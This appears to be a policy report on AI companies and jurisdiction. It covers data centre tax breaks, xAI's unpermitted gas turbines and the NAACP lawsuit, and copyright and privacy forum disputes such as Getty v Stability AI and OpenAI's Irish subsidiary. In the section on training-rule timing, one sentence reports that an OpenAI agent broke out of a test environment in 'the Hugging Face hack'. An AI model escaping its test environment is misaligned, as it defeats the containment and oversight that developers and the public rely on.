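JLARC has credited the exemption with more influence on investment than its critics have. In 2019 it estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. In 2024 it said it could not determine the exemption's exact importance, but concluded that it probably affects companies' decisions. Sales tax exemptions are regularly among their top considerations, along with power, land and skilled workers. The main American data centre markets without an exemption or a similar tax advantage, in California and northern New Jersey, are also relatively small.

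Some of this evidence is weak. Company representatives have a reason to say that the exemption matters, and California and New Jersey also have expensive land and electricity. Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the policy group Every Texan, told The Texas Tribune that taxes are "far from the most important" reason to choose a site. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed research on business incentives in general in 2018 and concluded that a typical incentive changes 2% to 25% of the decisions it rewards. The share is probably higher for data centres, because they spend unusually heavily on taxable equipment and can serve customers from far away.

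The percentage determines whether the exemption pays for itself. Virginia's tax department estimates that the data centre investments of 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, while the exemption saves the companies $3.2 billion. The table below uses those estimates to compare what Virginia would have gained or lost without the exemption, assuming that the state bears 74% of the forgone tax and localities the rest, as in 2023.

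| Share of investment lost without the exemption | State revenue | Local revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +$1.4 billion | −$0.3 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| 50% | +$0.3 billion | −$1.4 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 90% | −$1.3 billion | −$3.2 billion | −$4.5 billion |

Abolishing the exemption would have raised money overall if Virginia had lost less than about 38% of the investment as a result. The department itself estimates that losing 90% of the investment would have cost the state only $1.3 billion, but that is because the department subtracts the exempted tax from what Virginia collects, as though the state had paid that money out.

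Nathan Jensen, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that a state could lose half its data-centre investment and still be better off if it taxed the rest in full. By Virginia's figures, this is true for the state budget but false for state and local budgets combined, because counties collect property tax on the buildings and servers. Loudoun County gets 31% of its revenue from data centres. A county can therefore have good reason to defend an exemption that costs the state money.

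JLARC rates the exemption's benefits as moderate. For each dollar of tax it forgoes, Virginia recovers 48 cents in state revenue, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive. Each $1 million forgone supports 84 jobs, compared with 58 for the average incentive. Most of these jobs are in construction, so the benefit depends on companies continuing to build data centres in Virginia.

Electricity supply may limit data centre growth in Virginia before taxes do. JLARC forecasts that the state's demand for power would double within ten years if nothing constrained it, and found that meeting even half of that increase would be difficult. If more companies want to build than the grid can supply, Virginia could charge the tax, lose some applicants and still fill its available capacity.

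### Federal credits and write-offs

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress on widening the advanced manufacturing investment credit. Congress had created the credit in 2022 for factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and in July 2025 it raised the rate from 25% to 35% of the cost. OpenAI wanted the credit to also cover AI data centres, server manufacturers and parts for the electricity grid. It argued that this would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment.

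A 35% credit would be worth $3.5 billion to the $10 billion campus if the whole cost qualified, almost ten times the state exemption on the first set of servers. The case for it is weaker than for the chip credit, which Congress meant to bring back factories that companies had been building in Asia. Companies were already building data centres in the United States at record speed, and much of the money would probably have gone to projects that would have been built without it. Congress is not known to have granted the request.

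A business normally deducts the cost of servers from its taxable profit over several years, but the tax law of July 2025 permanently restored an immediate deduction of the full cost. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a company that buys $6 billion of servers can cut its first-year tax by $1.26 billion. It then has no deductions left for those servers in later years, so it only delays the tax. At a yearly interest rate of 8%, the delay is worth about $155 million compared with the ordinary schedule.

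The write-off covers most business equipment, so it is not a carve-out for AI. Profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft can use it immediately, while a developer that loses money has to carry the deduction forward until it has taxable profits.

### The reaction in 2026

*Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions by March 2026. Many of these states' proposals had not become law by December.

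| State | What happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Legislators ended the exemption for replacement servers | The governor wants to end the rest in the 2027–29 budget |
| Virginia | The legislature kept the exemption and taxed data centres' electricity | A legislative panel must report by December 15 |
| Texas | Senator Joan Huffman filed a repeal bill on November 10 | The legislature meets in January |
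| Pennsylvania | Both chambers passed repeal language in June | It had not reached the governor by September |

The Washington governor's office expects ending the state's tax exemption for replacement servers to raise $60 million a year, while ending the remaining exemptions for new data centres would raise just over $25 million. The exemption for replacement servers is also easier to remove, because a company cannot move its existing building and power connection, although it could still buy its next servers for a site elsewhere. Governor Bob Ferguson also wants to ban state and local agencies from signing confidentiality agreements about data centre projects.

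In Virginia, a Senate committee approved a budget that would have ended the state's tax exemption for data centres on January 1, 2027. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* reported the industry's warning that this could halt investment in the state. The final deal kept the exemption. The companies still face a new electricity tax, but this is a smaller loss than ending the exemption would have been.

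Governor Greg Abbott promised in November 2025 to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but he later proposed repealing the exemption, The Texas Tribune reported. KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026) cites Huffman's concern that the revenue loss is unsustainable. Warner and Thornton warn that legislators may also target the exemption for existing projects. That would be harder on companies than closing it to new projects, because companies with existing projects chose their sites with the exemption in mind.

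Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, replied that repeal would send a "hostile message" and endanger Texas's lead. He cited a study the coalition had commissioned, which credited data centres with $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024. That figure includes taxes on data centres that do not qualify for the exemption and on some that companies might have built without it, so it does not measure the exemption's return.

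Pennsylvania's attempt stalled despite support in both chambers, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). In February, Illinois governor JB Pritzker announced a two-year suspension of his state's exemption. Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026) reported that Wisconsin's exemption entered the 2023 budget without a Senate hearing on the identical bill, and that both major-party candidates for governor said they would end it.

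### Proposals to tax AI

Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity is the first statewide tax of its kind in the country, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). AI companies need large amounts of electricity, but the tax applies to all kinds of data centres, including those that store photographs or process bank payments. The legislature also told the panel reviewing the exemption to recommend ways to raise direct revenue from the industry and to consider AI's effect on employment, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*.

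Other proposals would tax the use of AI. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government. He admitted that this was not in his economic interest. In October, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments explore taxes related to automated labour. These developers have been fairly open to taxes on AI, while the trade group for data centres has fought to keep the industry's exemption.

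A tax on revenue would be harder to avoid than a tax on computing. If one state taxed each hour of training, a company could train in another state and sell the same model. A national tax on training could push the work abroad. A 3% tax on sales to American customers would work like a market-access rule, because the company would owe it wherever its servers were. It would raise $300 million a year on $10 billion of annual sales, and the government would not need to measure computing.

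### Bargaining power over safety laws

A developer that wants a lighter safety law could offer a state a data centre or threaten to cancel one. Even without a threat, a state that depends on the industry's taxes might hesitate to pass a law the industry dislikes. But there is no public evidence that a developer has traded a data centre for a weaker frontier safety law.

The closest case is from Virginia, where Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on discrimination by AI systems in March 2025, partly because he thought it would discourage business investment. He was making a general argument about the business climate, and the veto is not known to have been part of a data centre deal. The bill also did not address catastrophic risk.

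The frontier safety laws suggest that this power has limits. California passed SB 53 without having a data centre exemption it could threaten to withdraw. New York and Illinois had exemptions when they passed their laws, and Illinois also required yearly audits, which the other two laws do not. A developer could not have escaped any of the three laws by moving a data centre. The company negotiating for a site is often a cloud provider or a builder, which may care much more about electricity than about a developer's safety framework.

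States may now have the stronger bargaining position. At an October 2026 meeting on Virginia's exemption, Delegate Vivian Watts said "we have leverage we never had before" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*). JLARC had already suggested using the exemption to make companies address problems such as energy use. A legislature could attach safety conditions in the same way. However, these would bind only companies that claimed the exemption, and a developer could avoid them by paying the tax or renting servers in another state.

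## xAI's gas turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local grid could supply it with electricity. It ran gas turbines there without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, it put most of the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the regulator agreed that they needed no permit. A federal judge rejected that interpretation of the law in October 2026, more than a year after the first turbines arrived in Southaven.

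### Permits and nonroad engines

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it starts building a large stationary source of pollution. For a plant of simple gas turbines, "large" generally means it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year if it ran constantly at full power. The applicant has to model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. States and some counties issue most of these permits under plans that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved.

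The Act treats portable machines differently. The manufacturer certifies that a "nonroad engine", such as a diesel generator on a trailer, meets federal standards, and the owner needs no construction permit if the engine stays in one place for no more than 12 months.

The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to the federal emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards have long covered gas turbines, including ones mounted on vehicles, according to the EPA's 2026 turbine rule in the Federal Register. The EPA has also never written nonroad standards for turbines. If putting a turbine on a trailer were enough to make it a nonroad engine, a company could assemble a power station that needed no construction permit and didn't have to meet any federal emission standard.

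### Memphis

xAI said it built Colossus in 122 days, inside a former appliance factory. The local utility could supply only 8 megawatts at first, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power supplier, did not approve another 150 until November 2024. xAI used turbines to fill the gap.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal nonprofit, complained to the Shelby County Health Department that August. The department, which issues air permits in Memphis, said it had no authority over turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines that it meant to keep. SELC's aerial photographs from March showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images from April showed heat coming from 33.

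Many nearby residents are Black, and their neighbourhoods already had a refinery, a steel mill and a gas power plant. Residents objected that they had no say before the turbines started. In June 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, gave formal notice that it intended to sue over the lack of permits. About two weeks later, on July 2, the county granted a permit for the 15 turbines.

*xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) summarises a CNBC documentary. The count of 35 in the title dates from before the permit, although SELC still saw at least 24 turbines on the site when the county granted it. Owen reports that the data centre's uneven power demand was damaging the turbines. That ended xAI's plan to run Colossus off the grid, and the company kept gas units and batteries as backup.

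The permit capped nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, at 87 tons a year and carbon monoxide at 94 tons. Both caps are just below the 100 tons at which federal law requires a further operating permit. The caps were also a way to stay under a threshold, but xAI had to accept much lower emissions. SELC had estimated that the 35 unpermitted turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or at least 34 tons each. The permit allows less than six tons per turbine.

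### Across the state line

In 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, took over a former power plant site in Southaven to supply Colossus 2. That July, the month of the Memphis permit, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there would be exempt. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the regulator exempted the turbines because it considered them mobile, since each sat on a trailer, and temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months.

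It is unclear whether xAI chose Mississippi for this reading of the law. An old power plant site close to the data centre would have been attractive anyway, and Shelby County had accepted much the same argument for a year. But the move put most of the new turbines outside the county's jurisdiction just as the county began to require permits. The federal statute was the same in both states, so the company gained only from a difference in how local officials applied it. Ahern worries about similar differences in how the EU's regulatory sandboxes are run.

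The NAACP's complaint says that the companies began installing turbines in August 2025 and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) included thermal drone images of turbines running that winter. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal air permits, citing communications between the company and regulators. That was twice the number xAI had admitted, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem* (Loynds, 2026) notes that most of the generators are on the Mississippi side.

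Mississippi did require a permit for the permanent plant. Its permit board approved 41 turbines and upheld that decision after a two-day hearing in November 2026, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. The permit makes the future plant lawful unless a court overturns it, but it does not settle whether xAI could run the temporary turbines without a permit.

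The regulator has been less lenient about water permits. In the same month, it alleged that an xAI subsidiary had started building a data centre in Southaven without the required ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company was cooperating to resolve the matter.

### What the EPA's 2026 rule changed

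In January 2026 the EPA published new emission standards for turbines. Their main change for turbines on trailers was to create a category with lighter requirements. The earlier standards already covered these turbines, and the new rule only confirms this in a footnote. TechRadar's *Tough luck, Elon* nevertheless presented the rule as closing a loophole that had let xAI deploy portable turbines without permits.

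| How a turbine counts | Construction permit | Emission standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stationary turbine | Required if the plant is large enough | 5 to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides for most new gas turbines, with regular tests |
| Temporary stationary turbine | Required if the plant is large enough, with a simpler review | 25 parts per million, with a manufacturer's certificate and a test every five years |
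| Nonroad engine | None | None exists yet for turbines |

A temporary turbine may stay in one place for up to 24 months, twice as long as Mississippi had allowed. The category is open to turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 85 megawatts. The Southaven turbines average about 18 megawatts, so their size would not exclude them. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a set of corrections signed in July, makes clear that companies can choose whether to use the category.

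The EPA anticipated some obvious ways around the 24-month limit on temporary turbines. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, so the owner can be liable for violations from the first day. Replacing a temporary turbine with another, or moving it to another part of the same site, does not extend the limit.

The rule could also lead to a much larger exemption. If the EPA later adopts nonroad standards for portable turbines, turbines certified to meet them will no longer count as stationary. Clark Hill, a law firm, points out that they would then not need construction permits. The EPA declined to grant a full exemption now because doing so could leave the turbines with no emission standards. Commenters had also warned that gathering many temporary turbines in one place, as xAI has done, could affect air quality.

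The rule as a whole disappointed environmental groups. Hayden Hashimoto, a lawyer quoted in Clean Air Task Force's *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026), called it "far weaker than what was proposed in 2024". The EPA's fact sheet, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), estimates that the rule will cut nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons a year nationwide by 2032. The NAACP says the Southaven turbines alone could emit almost six times that amount.

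### The lawsuits

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision, which lets private parties enforce the law. They want pollution controls and civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice represent them.

The federal government then took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. Judge Debra Brown denied the request on October 19. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

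On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan and that citizen suits were constitutional. She agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that that view did not bind the court.

Bot Mutiny describes the ruling as a decision on xAI's motion to dismiss, not on whether the company broke the law. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* goes a little too far in describing it as a finding that xAI had probably violated the state's air rules, because a judge considering such a motion assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true. Still, the company has lost its main legal defence in that court. It has asked an appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on its Grok model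 for targeting. No final judgment had been reported by early December.

Southaven residents have filed a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies replied that several of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories".

### xAI's case and the emissions figures

xAI's best argument is that it asked the regulator and followed the answer. A company cannot plan if a court can later punish it for doing what the responsible agency allowed. This is a good reason to reduce a penalty, but a weaker reason to let the turbines keep running. SELC had been disputing the same exemption in Memphis since 2024, so xAI knew that the regulator's reading might not survive.

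xAI also had practical reasons not to wait for the grid, since its expensive chips would have sat idle while competitors trained their models. The company said that its temporary turbines in Memphis complied with the law and that pollution controls would make the permanent installation the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country. Supporters in both states pointed to jobs and investment. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced in January 2026 that xAI would spend more than $20 billion in Southaven and create hundreds of permanent jobs, with the help of state tax exemptions.

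Most of the public emissions figures are calculations of what the turbines could emit, which may be more than they actually emit. The NAACP's complaint gives a figure of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for the 27 turbines in Southaven. If 495 megawatts of turbines ran all year, that would be about 0.8 pounds per megawatt-hour, which is plausible for trailer-mounted models. The EPA says most of these models are guaranteed to emit no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. Catalytic controls that reached 5 parts per million, the standard for large, heavily used turbines, would cut emissions to about a fifth of the complaint's total.

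Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* cites a much higher alleged figure of more than 5,000 tons a year, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Emitting 5,000 tons at the same rate per megawatt-hour would take almost 1,500 megawatts of turbines, so the higher figure probably covers many more units.

The air measurements are less conclusive. The city of Memphis tested the air at several sites in June 2025 and reported no dangerous pollution levels, but SELC objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels close to Colossus had risen by 79%. However, peaks can rise much more than averages, and satellite data cannot easily separate the turbines' emissions from those of other industry nearby.

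### Would a rule on training also come too late?

The turbines served one company's models. The rules at issue covered air quality, so even if xAI broke them, it did not escape any duty to test Grok or report incidents. The case is more useful as an example of a company building faster than officials can decide on permits. The Memphis permit took about six months from application to approval, while xAI said it built the whole data centre in four months.

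Penalties may not change that calculation. One violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. If running turbines without a permit let a company open a $20 billion data centre a year early, and its investors expected a 10% return, waiting for the permit would cost it $2 billion, more than the largest possible fine. An order to switch the turbines off would be a stronger deterrent, but only if the court issued it while the company still needed them.

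The EPA may make early construction easier. Its page on data centres lists a planned change to the definition of "begin actual construction", the point at which a company must already have its permit.

A safety rule for training would face the same timing problem. The state laws rely on disclosure and later penalties rather than advance approval. A training permit that took six months would be a serious burden, and developers would have a strong reason to argue that a particular run was only a test. The FRONTIER Act's proposed suspension orders would avoid the wait by letting the government stop a dangerous training run without having to approve every safe one, but officials would first have to know about the danger.

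Breaches of AI safety rules would be harder to detect than turbines. SELC could count turbines from the air and see which ones were hot, but a photograph can't show what a data centre is training or whether the developer skipped a safety test. Late enforcement might do less harm with AI in one respect, since turbines pollute from their first day and a model may do no damage until someone uses it. But the Hugging Face hack is a reason not to rely on this, because OpenAI's agent was still in a test environment when it broke out.

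The state safety laws also lack a citizen-suit provision like the one that let the NAACP take xAI to court. Earthjustice, in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), calls citizen suits an "essential backstop" for when regulators fail to hold polluters accountable. In Southaven, the state regulator had accepted the company's reading and the Justice Department wanted the case dismissed, so without the NAACP there probably would have been no case. California, New York and Illinois leave enforcement of their frontier laws to state officials. If those officials accepted a developer's generous reading of an exemption, nobody else could sue under that law to challenge it.

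## Choosing where to train models and where to be based

xAI's turbines crossed a state line but stayed under the same federal air pollution law. A company that crosses a national border can come under a different law altogether. An AI developer can also split itself up, renting servers in one country, registering its headquarters in a second and employing researchers in a third.

Three disputes tested how much a company gains by choosing where to train its models or where to be based. Stability AI was based in the United Kingdom but trained an image generator elsewhere. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary and gained a new lead regulator while Italy was investigating it. Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore before Meta bought it.

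### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a company incorporated in England, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In January 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and businesses, sued Stability in the High Court in London for copying millions of pictures without permission. Stability accepted that the model's training had used at least some images from Getty's websites.

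UK copyright law covers only copying that takes place in the UK. Training a model involves a lot of copying. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) explains that the developer downloads each picture, stores it on a server and makes temporary copies in the memory of its chips. Stability said all this had happened on rented Amazon servers outside the country. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about training shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. The court therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed pictures breaks UK law.

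Nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability chose foreign servers to avoid British copyright law. The academics who developed the first version worked in Germany, and Stability gave them access to its servers over the internet. But a company that wanted to avoid the law could do so cheaply by renting computing power abroad. It would not have to move any staff, and its British customers would not notice.

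Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Someone who knowingly imports unlicensed copies of a novel to sell in London is therefore liable even if they were printed abroad. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were like those books, because making the weights in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs.

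Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so the Act can apply to software stored in the cloud. The law firm summary *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by Paul, Weiss, adds that she treated downloads of the weights in the UK as imports. But she held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the photographs altered the weights during training, but the weights stored only patterns and features. On the court's findings, the weights therefore contained none of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark ruling, because some early versions of the model generated images with its watermark.

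Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, so the judge did not have to decide what the model contained. A later claimant with evidence that a model had memorised particular works could bring a stronger case.

A win for Getty also would not have covered models that people use through a website hosted abroad. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that these users never receive the weights, so nobody imports anything.

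| How the model reaches British users | High Court's ruling | If Getty wins its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the UK | Owners can sue over the copying done in training | No change |
| Trained abroad, with weights that people download in the UK | No claim over the weights if they store no copies | Owners can sue over the import |
| Trained abroad and hosted abroad | No claim over the weights | Probably no change |

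Getty's interpretation would therefore burden open models most. A developer could avoid it by keeping its weights on a foreign server and selling access, as most frontier developers already do.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her as calling the issue a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, but no judgment had been widely reported by early December. In the meantime, Gringras and Righini (2025) conclude in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training models abroad "face little legal threat" inside the UK. That is fair for claims over training, but rights owners can still sue over what a model generates for British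 users.

### A German court and American training

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers in Germany, sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, in a regional court in Munich. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that in 2026 the court ruled on copying that had taken place in the United States, relying on German law on collecting societies to do so. It considered the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, and decided against Suno. The court also held that the model contained copies of the songs, because people could get the originals back out.

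That last finding contradicts the London ruling, although the two courts considered different models and different evidence. A higher court could overturn the Munich ruling, which came from a court of first instance. If its approach survives, developers will find it harder to escape lawsuits by training models far from the people whose work they copy. They could still benefit from training where the law is lenient, because the court judged the copying done in the United States by American law. The result might have been different if Suno had trained its model in a country that permits such copying.

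Countries differ a good deal on what they permit.

| Place | Commercial training on copyrighted works | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No specific exception; the one for data analysis covers only non-commercial research | Yes, the developer generally needs a licence |
| European Union | Allowed if the developer has lawful access | Yes, by reserving rights in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable notice |
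| United States | Depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case | The law sets out no opt-out |
| Japan | Allowed for uses that are not meant for enjoying the work, unless they unreasonably harm the owner | No general opt-out |
| Singapore | Allowed if the developer has lawful access | No, and a contract cannot take the right away |

Japan and Singapore are the most permissive of the five, but both limit what a company can copy. In Japan, official guidance from 2024 suggests that the exception does not cover training meant to make a model reproduce a particular work's expression. Singapore requires lawful access, so a developer that gets around a paywall is not protected.

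No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training to either country because of its copyright law. Electricity, chips and land matter too, and Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019 because they used so much power. Most American developers train in the United States and accept uncertainty about whether fair use covers their training, which can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

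### Recital 106 of the EU AI Act

The EU has tried to make the place of training irrelevant to a provider's copyright duties. Recital 106 of the AI Act says that any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should meet the Act's duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

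Suppose a French photo agency marks its website to refuse data mining, and a developer copies the pictures on servers in Japan to train a model. Japanese law may allow the copying. But if the developer then offers the model in Europe, under the recital its copyright policy should respect the agency's refusal.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's recitals, which form its preamble, have no binding force and cannot justify departing from its articles. The AI Act's legal effect therefore depends on how much its articles achieve without the recital.

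Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires these providers to have a copyright policy, which must in particular identify and respect copyright owners' refusals to let their work be mined for data. A developer in California or Tokyo that offers a model in the EU therefore needs a policy even if a court ignores Recital 106, which says the duty applies wherever the model was trained.

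The required scope of that policy is less certain. A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Japan, so a policy of obeying EU law need not cover it. The recital contradicts this reading, and a court may use a recital to choose between two possible meanings of an article. The developer's reading would also give the clause about refusals little effect, since the largest developers train mostly outside Europe. The Commission has the better argument, although the Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on it.

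Even on the Commission's reading, the AI Act does not extend copyright law. The French agency could not use recital 106 to sue for infringement over the copies in Japan. It could complain to the developer or the AI Office, and the AI Office could fine the developer for lacking a proper policy, but the agency would receive none of the money. The duty also applies only if the developer offers the model in Europe, and Meta has already withheld a model from the European market.

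### OpenAI's Irish subsidiary

OpenAI's dispute with Italy was about which regulator could punish it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a company with no office in Europe if it offers services to people there. If the company has no EU office, each country's regulator can investigate it separately. Once it has one, the regulator in the country of its main or only establishment normally leads cross-border cases, consulting the others and issuing the decision. Under this "one-stop shop", the company deals with one authority.

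OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, according to the dates in a later judgment by the court in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| March 20, 2023 | ChatGPT suffers a data breach |
| March 24, 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish subsidiary |
| March 30, 2023 | Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily bans ChatGPT from processing Italians' data |
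| January 26, 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| February 15, 2024 | Ireland's regulator notifies OpenAI that it recognises the Irish establishment |
| November 2, 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| March 18, 2026 | The court annuls the decision |

The Garante found that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. It also faulted the company's privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to report the breach to the Garante. Besides the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

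By then the Garante knew that Ireland had become the lead regulator, so it split the case. It sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete before February 15, 2024. OpenAI replied that the whole case should have moved.

The court agreed with OpenAI, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main or only EU establishment while a case is pending, the case passes to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that, by its own wording, the opinion was "mainly" about continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and added that a regulator should not have to examine the details of a violation to find out whether it has the power to act. Regulators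 elsewhere had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The judge annulled both the fine and the campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante can challenge a judgment like this only before Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. No ruling from that court had been widely reported by early December 2026.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, argues that the ruling could leave an "enforcement vacuum". Italy has lost the case, but Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The critique gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU office. If DeepSeek opened one and a regulator recognised it a month before the first fine, all the pending national cases could collapse.

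There is a real risk that no regulator can punish the earlier conduct, but this is not yet proven. According to the 2019 opinion, the case continues under the new lead regulator, which assumes that the regulator can finish it. Nobody will know whether Ireland can punish the earlier conduct until it tries or a court rules. The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI went to Ireland to defeat the Italian case. It formed the subsidiary before the Italian ban and ten months before the formal proceedings. It did so four days after the breach, which is suspiciously soon, but a company would usually start planning a subsidiary earlier than that. Many American technology companies have had their European base in Dublin for years, partly because of tax and language.

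A company that wanted to copy the manoeuvre would face some limits. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that a central office counts as a main establishment only if it takes the decisions about how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry them out. An office that only receives post should therefore not qualify. But the test offers little protection if nobody applies it, and the Rome court did not examine OpenAI's Irish operations for itself. National regulators also keep an emergency power to act for up to three months, so Italy might still be able to impose a short ban like the one in 2023.

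Moving to Ireland does not guarantee lenient treatment either. Critics have long accused the Irish regulator of being slow, and in 2023 it did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Other regulators objected, the Board overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The AI Act avoids much of this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission's AI Office supervises their providers wherever they are based.

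### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

The move had commercial advantages. Some American AI developers don't offer their models in China, and Manus had built its product partly on Anthropic's. American investors were also wary. Rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in some Chinese AI companies. That May, Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking about an investment in Manus led by Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm.

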